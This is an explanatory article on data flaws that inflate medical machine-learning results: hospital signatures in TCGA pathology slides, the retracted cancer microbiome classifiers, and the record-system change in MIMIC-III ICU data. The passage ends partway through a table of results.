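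Shang and colleagues avoided zero-padding k-space because it "falsely inflates reconstruction performance". But the scans in four of their 14 test datasets were already accelerated, and for these they used k-space that had been filled in. The scans for their radiologist study came from one of these four datasets. The radiologists rated every image from the mixed-data model at 3.2-fold acceleration as good enough for diagnosis. Frenklak and colleagues' results suggest that filling in the data could have made these images look closer to the reference than they would in a real accelerated scan. The size of any bias is unknown because the data were filled in with a different method from the one being tested.

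Scans actually acquired with fewer measurements avoid this problem. *Training deep learning based dynamic MR image reconstruction using synthetic fractals* (2026) reports a test on heart scans acquired this way. A network trained on computer-generated fractals produced images similar in quality to those from a network trained on real heart scans. The test covered one sampling pattern and one type of network.

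## Tumour slides that reveal the hospital they came from

The faults in the MRI databases often affected whole archives, so no split into training and test data could reveal them. Tumour slides differ between hospitals because each hospital prepares them in its own way. Researchers can therefore train a model without the slides from some hospitals and measure how much its score falls on those slides.

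### The Cancer Genome Atlas and its contributors

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public US archive with more than 20,000 digital slide images of 24 tumour types, along with clinical and genetic data. *Biased data, biased AI* (Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues, 2023) traced 8,579 of the slides to 141 hospitals and other institutions, 57 of which supplied slides of only one type of cancer.

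To make a slide, a laboratory freezes the tissue or preserves it in formalin and paraffin wax, then cuts a thin slice. It stains the slice with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other material pink. Freezing and formalin leave different marks on the tissue, and the colours depend on the stain recipe and how long the slice spends in each stain. Scanners also differ in calibration, resolution and image compression. Together these differences make each hospital's slides recognisable.

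TCGA documents each sample's institution with a two-character code in the sample's name, but many studies overlooked the institution's effect on the images. A hospital has a different code for each type of cancer, and the same hospital can appear under several names, such as "Memorial Sloan Kettering" and "MSKCC". An analyst who grouped slides from several cancers by code alone could therefore put the same hospital in both the training and test sets.

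### Identifying the hospital from the image

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained a neural network to identify the hospital that had submitted a slide. They used TCGA slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. For each hospital, they calculated the AUROC for distinguishing its slides from those of the other hospitals. Averaged across hospitals, it ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear-cell kidney cancer. A network that used the patients' clinical details instead of the images reached only 0.623 on average.

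Colour normalisation, a common remedy, adjusts the colours of each image towards a common standard. Howard and colleagues tried several versions, including conversion to greyscale, but the average AUROC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer. Normalisation made some colour statistics more alike across hospitals but had little effect on texture, which is how the brightness of neighbouring pixels is related. In the breast cancer slides, texture statistics still differed more between hospitals than any colour statistic did. Texture also carries information about the tumour, so evening it out would be risky.

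A signature becomes a shortcut only if the hospitals also differ in what the model has to predict, as they often do in TCGA. Among the breast cancer patients, age, ancestry, hormone receptor status and the frequency of mutations in the gene TP53 all varied significantly by hospital. Tumour stage varied by hospital in all six cancers. There were only two hospitals where most of the breast cancer patients got worse within three years, so a model could predict a poor outcome by recognising those hospitals' slides.

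To compare the effects of biology and staining, Howard and colleagues ran a simulation with breast cancer slides from one hospital. They trained networks to pick out 23 target slides from a set of 69. In some runs the difference was biological, with more of the targets coming from tumours without oestrogen receptors. In others it was technical, with the targets' hue, saturation and brightness raised by up to 5%. When all the targets had the colour change, the AUROC was 1.00, and no normalisation method lowered it below 0.934.

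These values resemble those for real hospitals, which Howard and colleagues took as evidence that technical differences are the main cause of the signature. The simulation shows that a slight colour change is enough to make slides identifiable, but it cannot show how much of the real signature comes from staining, since scanners and image compression could have a similar effect.

### Keeping each hospital in one fold

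In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into *k* parts, called folds. They train a model on all but one fold, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. Ordinary cross-validation spreads each hospital's slides across folds. Howard and colleagues proposed preserved-site cross-validation, a grouped split that keeps all of a hospital's slides in one fold.

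Assigning hospitals at random could leave a fold with very few positive cases. Howard and colleagues therefore treat the assignment as an optimisation problem. Let *n*(*s*, *f*) be the number of patients at hospital *s* with answer *f*, such as "mutated" or "not mutated", and let *m*(*s*, *c*) be 1 if hospital *s* is in fold *c* and 0 otherwise. The aim is to minimise

Σ [Σₛ *m*(*s*, *c*) *n*(*s*, *f*) − *N*(*f*)/*k*]²

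where *N*(*f*) is the total number of patients with answer *f*, and the outer sum runs over all folds and answers. The first term in the brackets is the number of such patients in the fold, and the second is the number it would have if the folds were perfectly balanced.

Suppose there are four hospitals and two folds:

| Hospital | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 30 |
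| C | 20 | 20 |
| D | 10 | 20 |

A perfectly balanced fold would have 40 positives and 40 negatives. Pairing A with B gives one fold with 50 positives and 40 negatives and another with 30 positives and 40 negatives, so the error is 10² + 0² + 10² + 0² = 200. Pairing A with D gives an error of 400, and pairing A with C gives 1,000. Putting one hospital in a fold by itself gives at least 1,600. Pairing A with B is therefore the best choice.

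Howard and colleagues used three folds and tested 58 predictions. For 32 of them, the folds were as well balanced as in an ordinary split. Seven had an imbalance of more than ten patients in at least one fold. All seven were in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed.

### How much accuracy fell

Keeping the hospitals apart lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict when hospitals were mixed, 51 had a lower AUROC with preserved-site folds, and 20 could no longer be predicted significantly better than by guessing. The table shows some of the predictions that got worse.

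| Prediction | Cancer | AUROC, hospitals mixed | AUROC, hospitals apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion | Squamous lung | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Progression within three years | Squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous tumour type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Some of the scores below 0.5 may be due to chance, because a few of these genetic changes are rare. Scores for features that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade, were mostly unaffected, as were those for some mutations, including BRAF in colorectal cancer. Earlier studies had successfully predicted BRAF mutations in patients from outside TCGA, which suggests that preserved-site folds can indicate which results will hold for patients from other sources.

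Reliance on shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. A model that uses only real features of the tumour may also do worse on slides from an unfamiliar laboratory, because they look different from its training examples.

### Hospital signatures in networks trained for other tasks

Howard and colleagues trained their network to recognise hospitals. Dehkharghanian and colleagues asked whether networks trained for other purposes also pick up the signature. They compared DenseNet121, trained on ordinary photographs, with KimiaNet, which has the same structure but was trained to classify cancer types in TCGA. Each network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. The researchers left both networks unchanged and trained a small classifier to identify the hospital from the features.

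For the 24 largest contributors, the classifier identified the source correctly 70% of the time with DenseNet121's features and 86% with KimiaNet's. KimiaNet's features also did better within every cancer type, by 14 percentage points on average, so their advantage did not come only from recognising cancers that certain hospitals had supplied.

Dehkharghanian and colleagues concluded that KimiaNet had used hospital signatures to classify cancers. This is plausible because many institutions supplied only one type of cancer. But training on any tissue slides might make a network more sensitive to fine differences in stain and texture, whether or not those differences helped it classify cancers. Training a version of KimiaNet on data with the same mix of cancers from every hospital would help distinguish these explanations.

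### The robustness index

Pathology now relies heavily on foundation models, which developers train on small image patches from slides, mostly without diagnostic labels. These models turn each patch into a set of numerical features. If patches from the same hospital have similar features even when only one shows a tumour, other models built on those features can rely on differences between hospitals instead of signs of disease.

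de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the robustness index to measure this. They took 2,000 TCGA patches from five cancer types and five institutions and found each patch's 50 nearest neighbours. The index is the number of neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same institution, counted over all patches. Of ten foundation models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier could identify the institution from its features with 99.3% accuracy.

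A later version of the index, from a benchmark called PathoROB, counts only two kinds of neighbour. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) defines it as SO/(SO + OS), where SO is the number of neighbours with the same biology from a different hospital, and OS is the number with different biology from the same hospital. The index runs from 0 to 1.

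Suppose two models each find ten neighbours for a tumour patch:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, same hospital | 4 | 6 |
| Tumour, another hospital (SO) | 3 | 1 |
| Normal, same hospital (OS) | 2 | 3 |
| Normal, another hospital | 1 | 0 |
| Original index | 7/6 = 1.17 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| Later index | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

With both models, seven of the ten neighbours show a tumour, so a majority vote would classify the patch correctly. But most of the tumours Model 2 finds are from the same hospital as the patch, and its features are more likely to cause errors when the hospital does not predict the diagnosis. For the same set of neighbours, whenever the original index is above 1, the later index is above 0.5, because both mean that SO is larger than OS.

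Kömen and colleagues used PathoROB to test 20 foundation models on patches from 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, the hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier built on such features labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) cites index scores from 0.463 to 0.877 for these models, and a correlation of 0.692 between the index and the amount of training data.

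The bias can also affect the diagnosis of whole slides. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) built training sets from two hospitals at a time and gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis, but kept the test sets free of it. Accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, although CONCH and KEEP, two models trained on both images and text, lost little accuracy on TCGA breast cancer slides.

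### Training models to ignore stain and scanner

A model trained on fewer slides can score higher on the index. In *HERO*, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 575,000 slides from a single laboratory. They chose patches so that common tissue patterns did not dominate, and varied the stain colours at random. HERO scored 0.892, compared with 0.861 for Virchow2, which was trained on 3.1 million slides. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the higher score to any one of these choices.

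Further training, called fine-tuning, can also improve existing models. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten models and raised their average index from 0.72 to 0.87. Their version of Midnight-12k, called Mascaret, reached 0.924, the highest score in any of these studies. The team had not published its training method by September 2026.

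*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes an open method, SPECTRA. It uses PLISM, a dataset of closely matched slices of 46 types of human tissue, prepared with 13 staining protocols and each scanned on seven scanners. During training, the model receives a patch with one combination of stain and scanner and has to find the same spot among 900 patches from another combination. All 900 share the same stain and scanner, so the model has to use the tissue itself to find the match.

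The table compares the average index for five models. The original scores come from Filiot and colleagues, and the scores measured for SPECTRA differ from them by at most 0.011.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned by Waiv | Fine-tuned with SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.909 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.811 | 0.917 | 0.906 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.907 |
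| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.836 |

The SPECTRA scores are probably slightly optimistic, because its developers used the index to decide which stage of training to keep. Better evidence comes from tests that played no part in that choice, where all seven fine-tuned models became better on average at predicting gene activity from images and at classifying whole slides from a separate cancer archive.

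### Patches that the average hides

A model can have a high index even when many patches are unreliable. Grisi and colleagues examined the 11 nearest neighbours of each patch in Camelyon, a collection of lymph node slides from Dutch hospitals. Depending on the model, only 10% to 46% of patches had any SO or OS neighbours. The index excludes the other patches, so two models' scores can be based on different patches.

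Their alternative gives every patch its own margin:

margin = (*d*(OS) − *d*(SO)) / (*d*(OS) + *d*(SO))

Here *d*(SO) is the average distance to the five nearest SO patches, and *d*(OS) is the same for OS patches. If *d*(SO) is 0.20 and *d*(OS) is 0.30, the margin is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20. A negative margin means patches from the same hospital with a different diagnosis are closer than patches from other hospitals with the same diagnosis.

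On Camelyon, 20 foundation models had median margins ranging from −0.44 to 0.20. Virchow2 had one of the two highest medians, but 12.9% of its patches had a margin of zero or less. Every model had a negative average margin on its worst tenth of patches. When Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis were linked, models with higher medians tended to lose less accuracy (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets).

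The 20 models did not include fine-tuned versions such as Mascaret, so it is unclear how many negative margins fine-tuning removes. The method also requires hospital labels and can't find a source of bias that nobody has recorded.

### When hospitals treat different patients

Some differences between hospitals are real differences between their patients, and a method that removes every trace of the hospital could remove these too. For example, breast cancers in African American women are more often high-grade and more often lack all three receptors that guide treatment, so ancestry might be visible in the tissue itself.

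This makes the fall in AUROC for ancestry, from 0.798 to 0.507, harder to interpret. Only the University of Chicago contributed breast cancer slides mostly from patients of African ancestry. When its slides are in the test fold, the model has far fewer such patients to learn from. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that their method can hide a true association if it is present at only one hospital. They also found direct signs of a shortcut at Chicago, where models trained on mixed hospitals more often misclassified patients of European ancestry as having African ancestry, but that test included only three patients of European ancestry.

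Correcting the features carries a similar risk. Suppose a feature is 1 unit higher in tumours than in normal tissue, and staining at hospital A adds another 0.5. If 80% of hospital A's patches and 20% of hospital B's show tumours, the hospitals' averages differ by 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Subtracting each hospital's average removes the whole 1.1, although only 0.5 of it comes from staining.

ComBat, a widely used harmonisation method, is designed to remove each hospital's shift and scale while preserving biological differences. Carretero and colleagues found that it lowered their combined score for accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 tests, and they suggest that it may sometimes remove useful information. The robustness index has a related weakness because it counts any similarity between patches from the same hospital as confounding, even if the patients really are alike. A perfect score may therefore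 not always be desirable.

Fine-tuning on matched slides is less exposed to this problem, because the two images in each pair show the same or neighbouring slices of tissue. Filiot and colleagues argue that their fine-tuning mostly removed information irrelevant to biology, since all ten models performed better overall. However, two of the models each did slightly worse on one group of tests, and the fine-tuning may still have removed a biological signal that none of the tests measured.

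A study could separate technique from biology by changing one and holding the other fixed. PLISM holds the tissue nearly constant and changes the stain and scanner, so differences in a model's features come almost entirely from technique. The reverse experiment would send tissue from many hospitals to one laboratory for staining and scanning. If a model could still tell the hospitals apart, the differences would come from the patients or from earlier steps, such as how each hospital preserved the tissue. Comparing patients with similar recorded characteristics would help separate these causes.

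Testing within a single hospital also helps, but slides from the same hospital can have signatures of their own. Ebbert and Della Corte could identify which of nine prostate slides from one hospital a patch came from with 81% to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance. Each slide came from a different patient, so the accuracy could reflect the patient's biology, the preparation of the slide, or both. Using several slides from each tumour, prepared on different days, would make it possible to separate the two.

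## The cancer microbiome classifiers and their retraction

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), the archive that supplied most of these tumour slides, also holds DNA and RNA sequences from tumours, normal tissue and blood. In 2020, researchers reported that they could identify almost every type of cancer from traces of microbes in these sequences. In later recounts, most of the microbes were absent or far rarer than reported.

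### The 2020 claims

Sequencing machines read DNA in short pieces, called reads. Nearly all the reads from a tumour are human, but a few may come from bacteria or viruses. *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and Zhu, 2020) looked for such reads in 18,116 TCGA samples from 10,481 patients with 33 types of cancer. The study came from Rob Knight's group at the University of California San Diego.

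The team kept the 7.2% of reads that did not match the human genome and compared them with 59,974 microbial genomes using Kraken, a program that looks for exact matches of 31 DNA letters. About a third of these reads, or 2.5% of all reads, appeared to be microbial. This gave each sample a count for each of 1,993 genera, or groups of related species.

The team then corrected the counts for differences between laboratories and, using a random split of the data, trained a model for each cancer to distinguish it from all the others. Other models distinguished tumours from normal tissue in 15 cancers, and others identified a patient's cancer from microbial DNA in the blood. The team also sequenced new plasma samples and reported that microbial DNA separated 100 cancer patients from 69 healthy people. Three of the researchers started a company to commercialise the work.

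In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) reported that most of the TCGA models were 95% to 100% accurate. They attributed this accuracy to one fault in the microbial counts and another in the correction.

### Human reads counted as bacteria

Many microbial genomes in public databases are drafts, and some contain stretches of human DNA labelled as bacterial. Steven Salzberg of Johns Hopkins University, the critique's corresponding author, had co-written a paper on this problem in 2019. Knight's group overlooked this documented fault in the reference data it inherited.

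The group made the problem worse by relying on TCGA's earlier processing to remove human reads and by leaving the human genome out of the Kraken database, so Kraken could match a leftover human read only to a microbe. When Gihawi and colleagues compared the leftover reads from three cancers with a newer, complete human genome, they found an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample.

They then recounted the microbes with a database that contained the human genome and only finished bacterial genomes. The table shows the average number of reads per sample for the three genera most abundant in the original counts for 156 bladder cancer and normal bladder samples.

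| Genus | 2020 study | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

The recount changed both the filtering and the database, so it cannot show how much each contributed. In one bladder tumour, sample s2707, the 2020 study counted 327,985 *Streptococcus* reads and the recount found one. Gihawi and colleagues took the reads that had passed the old filter and compared them with 10,270 *Streptococcus* genomes, including drafts. They got 1,434,287 matches, and 98.1% of the matching reads were human. For the same reads, adding the human genome to the database cut the matches to 10,792.

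Poore and colleagues had checked for false matches by taking the reads that Kraken labelled as microbial in four cancers and comparing them with the same 59,974 microbial genomes again, using a slower and stricter program. Because 98.91% matched, they estimated a false-positive rate of 1.09%. But a human read that matched human DNA in a bacterial genome could pass both times, because the genomes were the same. Comparing the reads with the human genome would have shown that some were human.

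Knight's group replied in Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They found human sequence in only about 1% of the genomes in their Kraken database (583 genomes). Removing all 145 affected genera did not noticeably change the models' accuracy. They attributed the much lower recounts to the newer human genome, which was not available for the original study.

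A low rate of contamination can still produce large errors, as Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024), including Salzberg, explain in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*. The human DNA that contaminates bacterial genomes often consists of repeats, sequences that occur many times in the human genome. Suppose 10% of a sample's 1.4 million leftover human reads come from one family of repeats. A bacterial genome containing a single copy of that repeat could then match up to 140,000 of those reads.

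The point about the newer genome is more about who was to blame than whether the counts were right, since the reads it removes are human. Including an older human genome in the Kraken database would also have caught some of them. Gihawi and colleagues included the older version in their database, and it identified about 175,000 more human reads per bladder sample after they had already filtered the reads twice.

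The test without the 145 genera is better evidence for the defence, because it suggests that the models did not depend on the contaminated genomes. But the search for these genomes probably missed some. Sepich-Poore and colleagues later developed a more sensitive method, which found 229 contaminated genomes in a second database from the 2020 study, compared with 114 in the first search.

### How a zero became a label

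The second fault arose in the group's own processing. TCGA's samples had batch effects, which are systematic differences between groups of samples handled at different places or times. Poore and colleagues dropped samples with incomplete metadata, then corrected for these effects in two steps.

A method called Voom first put the counts on a logarithmic scale. In its basic form, a count *c* in a sample with *L* microbial reads becomes

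log₂[10⁶ × (*c* + 0.5) / (*L* + 1)]

Adding 0.5 to each count avoids taking the logarithm of zero. A count of zero becomes about −1 in a sample with 1 million microbial reads and about −3 in a sample with 4 million.

Supervised normalisation (SNM) then estimated and removed the effects of the sequencing centre, the hospital, the sequencing platform and other technical factors. The team set SNM to preserve differences between sample types, such as tumour, normal tissue and blood. They did not give it the cancer type, because some cancers had been sequenced at only one centre, so the effects of cancer type and centre could not be separated.

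That overlap can indirectly introduce information about the cancer type into the data. In a simplified example, no sample contains reads from a certain virus. Centre A sequenced 100 samples of cancer X with 4 million microbial reads each, and 100 samples of other cancers with 1 million each. Centre B sequenced 200 samples of other cancers with 4 million each. The correction shifts each centre's average to the overall average, −2.5.

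| Samples | Raw count | After Voom | After correction for centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer X, centre A | 0 | −3 | −3.5 |
| Other cancers, centre A | 0 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Other cancers, centre B | 0 | −3 | −2.5 |

Only cancer X now has a value below −3. If low values count as evidence for X, the virus has an AUROC of 0.50 in the raw counts, 0.67 after Voom and 1.00 after the correction.

Something similar happened with *Hepandensovirus*, which Salzberg described as a shrimp virus in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024). Gihawi and colleagues found no reads from it in any of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland. Among the other 17,546 samples, one had two reads and the rest had none. After both steps, 71 of the 79 adrenal samples had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value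 that low.

The models consisted of decision trees, which split samples by whether a value is above or below a threshold. A single threshold on the value for *Hepandensovirus* identifies 71 of the 79 adrenal cancers (90%) and wrongly includes only 0.4% of the other samples. That gives an AUROC of about 0.95, even though the virus was almost entirely absent from the data. *Hepandensovirus* was the most important feature in one of the models for this cancer.

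To test how well the models could classify tumours from such values alone, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero. They retrained the models on the corresponding corrected values, using the original code. The typical model identified 94% of the tumours of its cancer type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. Of the 32 models, 14 had an AUROC at least as high as in the 2020 study.

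The models for distinguishing tumours from normal tissue had a more direct problem, because the sample type, which they had to predict, had been an input to SNM. In head and neck cancer, all 906 samples had a raw count of zero for *Mulikevirus*. After SNM, 61 of the 70 normal samples had one of three values, and most of the 693 tumours had higher values.

*Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (gtonkinhill, 2023) shows how this can happen, using a simulation of 200 samples in four batches with no difference between two made-up diseases. SNM added no obvious signal when disease and batch were unrelated, but when one disease was more common in some batches, the corrected samples grouped by disease. The simulation gave SNM the disease label, so the result applies more directly to the tumour–normal models than to the cancer-type models, as gtonkinhill acknowledged after a correction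 from Knight's group.

### Whether the zeros prove a leak

Gihawi and colleagues showed that the corrected zeros predicted the cancer type. They inferred that the label had leaked, but could not say exactly where. Austin and Korem (2025) object in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features* that zeros can become predictive without a leak. Korem also co-authored Knight's defence.

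They used a simpler transformation, ln(*x*/*g*), where *x* is a microbe's share of the sample and *g* is the geometric mean of all the shares. They first added one millionth to every share to avoid zeros. In their simulated data, *g* was typically 0.018 in one group and 0.0009 in the other, so an absent microbe had a value of about −9.8 in the first group and −6.8 in the second. The formula doesn't use labels, and the difference comes from the other microbes in the sample. The transformation also produced differences between the groups in three of Gihawi and colleagues' four examples, the exception being *Mulikevirus*.

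This weakens the all-zero experiment as evidence of a leak, but it does not restore the biological claim. If a zero reflects the rest of the sample, and much of that is miscounted human DNA, the model may have learned nothing about microbes. Austin and Korem say their analysis does not validate the 2020 results.

Their formula also does not explain why 71 adrenal samples share a value to nine decimal places, since *g* normally differs from sample to sample. Quantile normalisation, which Poore and colleagues also applied to this version of the data, might explain it. This step uses no labels, forces all samples to have the same distribution of values, and can produce ties.

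Scoring an all-zero microbe after each step, as in the example with cancer X, would have shown whether the correction itself added information. To test generalisation, the group divided the samples into two halves balanced by centre and cancer type, corrected and trained on each half separately, and tested each model on the other half. This test could not show whether the correction added information, because centre and cancer type were linked in the same way in both halves. TCGA had recorded the centres and hospitals, so if the correction did create the labels, the group wrongly corrected for documented differences.

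### Knight's defence without the disputed step

Sepich-Poore and colleagues trained new models within each of seven sequencing centres, once on the raw counts and once on the corrected ones. The two sets of models had similar AUROCs and relied on similar genera. The raw counts therefore differed between cancers, so the correction cannot have been the only source of the models' accuracy.

However, a test within one centre cannot reveal a label that only distinguishes samples from different centres, because shifting all of a centre's values by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. In the example, the correction separates cancer X from the samples at centre B but moves it no further from the others at centre A. Sepich-Poore and colleagues accept that correcting for centre and hospital could in theory have introduced information about cancer type into the data, but consider the practical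 effect minimal.

They also reprocessed the archive with stricter removal of human reads, a cleaned microbial database and a different batch correction, ConQuR. A model trained on the new counts distinguished tumours of 24 cancer types, with an average AUROC of 0.95 for pairs of types. This is the strongest part of the defence because it avoids both faults that Gihawi and colleagues reported.

It does not show that the remaining signal comes from microbes in the tumours. As gtonkinhill pointed out, samples sequenced at the same centre still came from different hospitals, and each hospital could have added its own contamination. When gtonkinhill used normal tissue to remove background microbes from two cancers sequenced at Harvard, the original counts no longer grouped by cancer type. The same method had less effect on Gihawi and colleagues' recounts, either because few reads were left or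 because some of the signal was real. Testing models on samples from hospitals entirely left out of training, as Howard and colleagues did with the tumour slides, would help settle this.

Ge and colleagues also object to the RNA data, which made up 13,285 of the original 18,116 samples. The laboratories had captured RNA molecules by their long tails of repeated adenine, one of RNA's bases. Bacterial RNA lacks these tails, so any bacterial sequences in those samples are almost certainly contamination.

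### The retraction and its effects

*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. The editors had asked experts to review the criticism and the response, and concluded that some findings were affected and "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". According to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review, Knight accepted that the retraction was warranted but maintained that the major conclusions were true.

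By then, other papers had cited the study 610 times, as Retraction Watch reported. Gihawi and colleagues counted more than a dozen studies that had reused its data. One had predicted patients' survival and response to drugs from the corrected counts. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew that paper after they repeated the analysis with updated methods and could not reproduce their results, as they explain in their *Retraction Note*. The journal *iMeta* published an *Expression of Concern* (2024) about a study of microbes in adrenocortical carcinoma while the researchers reanalysed their data.

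### What survived in the 2025 reanalysis

In September 2025, Salzberg's group published a larger recount, which covered 5,734 whole-genome samples from 25 types of cancer and left out the RNA data. About half the samples came from tumours and half from normal tissue or blood, according to The Microbiologist. Ge and colleagues' preprint of the study compares the new counts for 4,550 of the samples with the 2020 counts. Half of the earlier counts were at least 56 times too high, and 5% were more than 9,000 times too high.

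The signals that survived mostly involve microbes that researchers had already linked to cancer. The table gives examples from the preprint.

| Microbe | Cancer | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Human papillomavirus (HPV) | Cervical | Over 1,000 reads from one strain in 50 of 64 tumours |
| HPV-16 | Head and neck | Over 1,000 reads in 33 of 171 tumours |
| *Bacteroides fragilis* | Rectal and colon | Most abundant species in rectal cancer, fourth in colon cancer |
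| *Helicobacter pylori* | Stomach | 17th most abundant species |

The evidence for HPV is the most convincing. Only one of the 66 non-tumour samples from cervical cancer patients had more than 1,000 HPV-16 reads, and all of the normal head and neck samples had fewer than 200. An earlier study using a different laboratory method had also found HPV in most of the cervical tumours. The result for *Helicobacter pylori* is weaker because the sample with the most reads, over 175,000, was normal tissue from a stomach cancer patient.

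Many of the other microbes were probably contaminants. *Escherichia coli* appeared in 4,440 of the 5,734 samples, and baker's yeast, a common contaminant in sequencing laboratories, appeared in 2,312. Ge and colleagues found no evidence of a microbial community in any of the cancers. They based this conclusion on the most abundant species and on microbes with known links to cancer, so their analysis does not directly test whether a classifier could distinguish the cancers.

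Gihawi, Wood and Clark (2025) provide a more direct test in *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer*. They analysed tumour genomes from 8,908 patients with 22 types of cancer, using Genomics England data instead of TCGA data. Batch effects in the Genomics England archive were small enough not to need correction. Only colorectal tumours had microbial communities distinct enough to identify them reliably.

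## Intensive-care records before and after a software change

MIMIC-III is an archive of intensive-care records from a hospital that replaced its record-keeping software partway through the years covered. TCGA recorded which centre had sequenced each cancer sample, but MIMIC-III's curators deliberately withheld the year of each patient's treatment to protect privacy. Most researchers therefore could not test a model year by year to see whether the software change affected it.

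### Two identifiers for one heart rate

The MIMIC-III database contains records from the intensive care units (ICUs) of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It covers 38,597 adults admitted between 2001 and 2012, with an average of 4,579 bedside observations per hospital admission (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*).

Until 2008, staff recorded these observations in a system called CareVue. The hospital then switched to MetaVision. Each type of measurement has an item number, and the two systems used different numbers. Heart rate is item 211 in CareVue and item 220045 in MetaVision. CareVue also let staff type in names freely, so misspellings and synonyms have their own numbers.

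MIMIC's curators documented the change, so analysts who treated items 211 and 220045 as unrelated measurements had overlooked the documentation. In their guide to the item numbers, the curators warn users to search for several numbers to find one kind of measurement, and give heart rate as the example. Their guide to the table of ICU stays describes a public column that shows which system each stay came from.

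### Dates shifted into the future

US privacy law required the curators to remove real dates. They moved each patient's dates forward by a random amount, so every stay appears to take place between 2100 and 2200. All the dates for one patient moved by the same amount, which preserves the time between events. The curators also kept the time of day, the day of the week and the approximate season. But a patient from 2003 may appear in 2170 and one from 2011 in 2120, so the shifted dates cannot show which patient was admitted first.

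Researchers could still use the public column to train a model on CareVue stays and test it on MetaVision stays, but they could not follow a model's accuracy from year to year or date smaller changes within one system. One such change came in 2004, when staff suddenly began recording item 6702, a measure of blood pressure, much more often.

### Testing models on later years

For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) obtained the real years under a special data use agreement. They selected 21,877 first ICU stays of at least 36 hours by patients over 15. Their models used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in the ICU and whether the stay would last more than three days. Of these patients, 7.4% died in the ICU.

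The inputs were gender, race and hourly averages of 181 vital signs and laboratory results. Because staff measure most of these only occasionally, more than 90% of the hourly values were missing. The researchers filled gaps with the most recent value and added inputs showing whether each value was new and how old it was.

They compared four ways of representing the measurements:

- Raw: each item number is a separate input.
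- Compressed: principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, reduces the raw inputs to 68 combined ones.
- Automatically grouped: software matches the items' text descriptions to a medical dictionary and groups items that share a concept.
- Expert-grouped: specialists sort the 181 items into 68 clinical categories, convert the values to common units and average them.

The four types of model were logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs; a random forest, which combines many decision trees; and two neural networks for time series, LSTM and GRU-D. GRU-D is designed for data with many gaps.

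The researchers then trained the models in three ways, each using only data from before the test year. One used data from 2001 and 2002, another used the year immediately before each test year, and the third used all earlier years. They also ran an ordinary random split for comparison.

The table shows the AUROC for predicting death. The yearly averages and falls are for models retrained each year on all earlier data. The largest fall is the drop from 2003, the first test year, to the worst later year.

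| Model | Measurements | Random split | Average over test years | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Raw | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Logistic regression | Expert-grouped | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | Raw | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Random forest | Expert-grouped | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | Raw | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| LSTM | Expert-grouped | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
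| GRU-D | Raw | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| GRU-D | Expert-grouped | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

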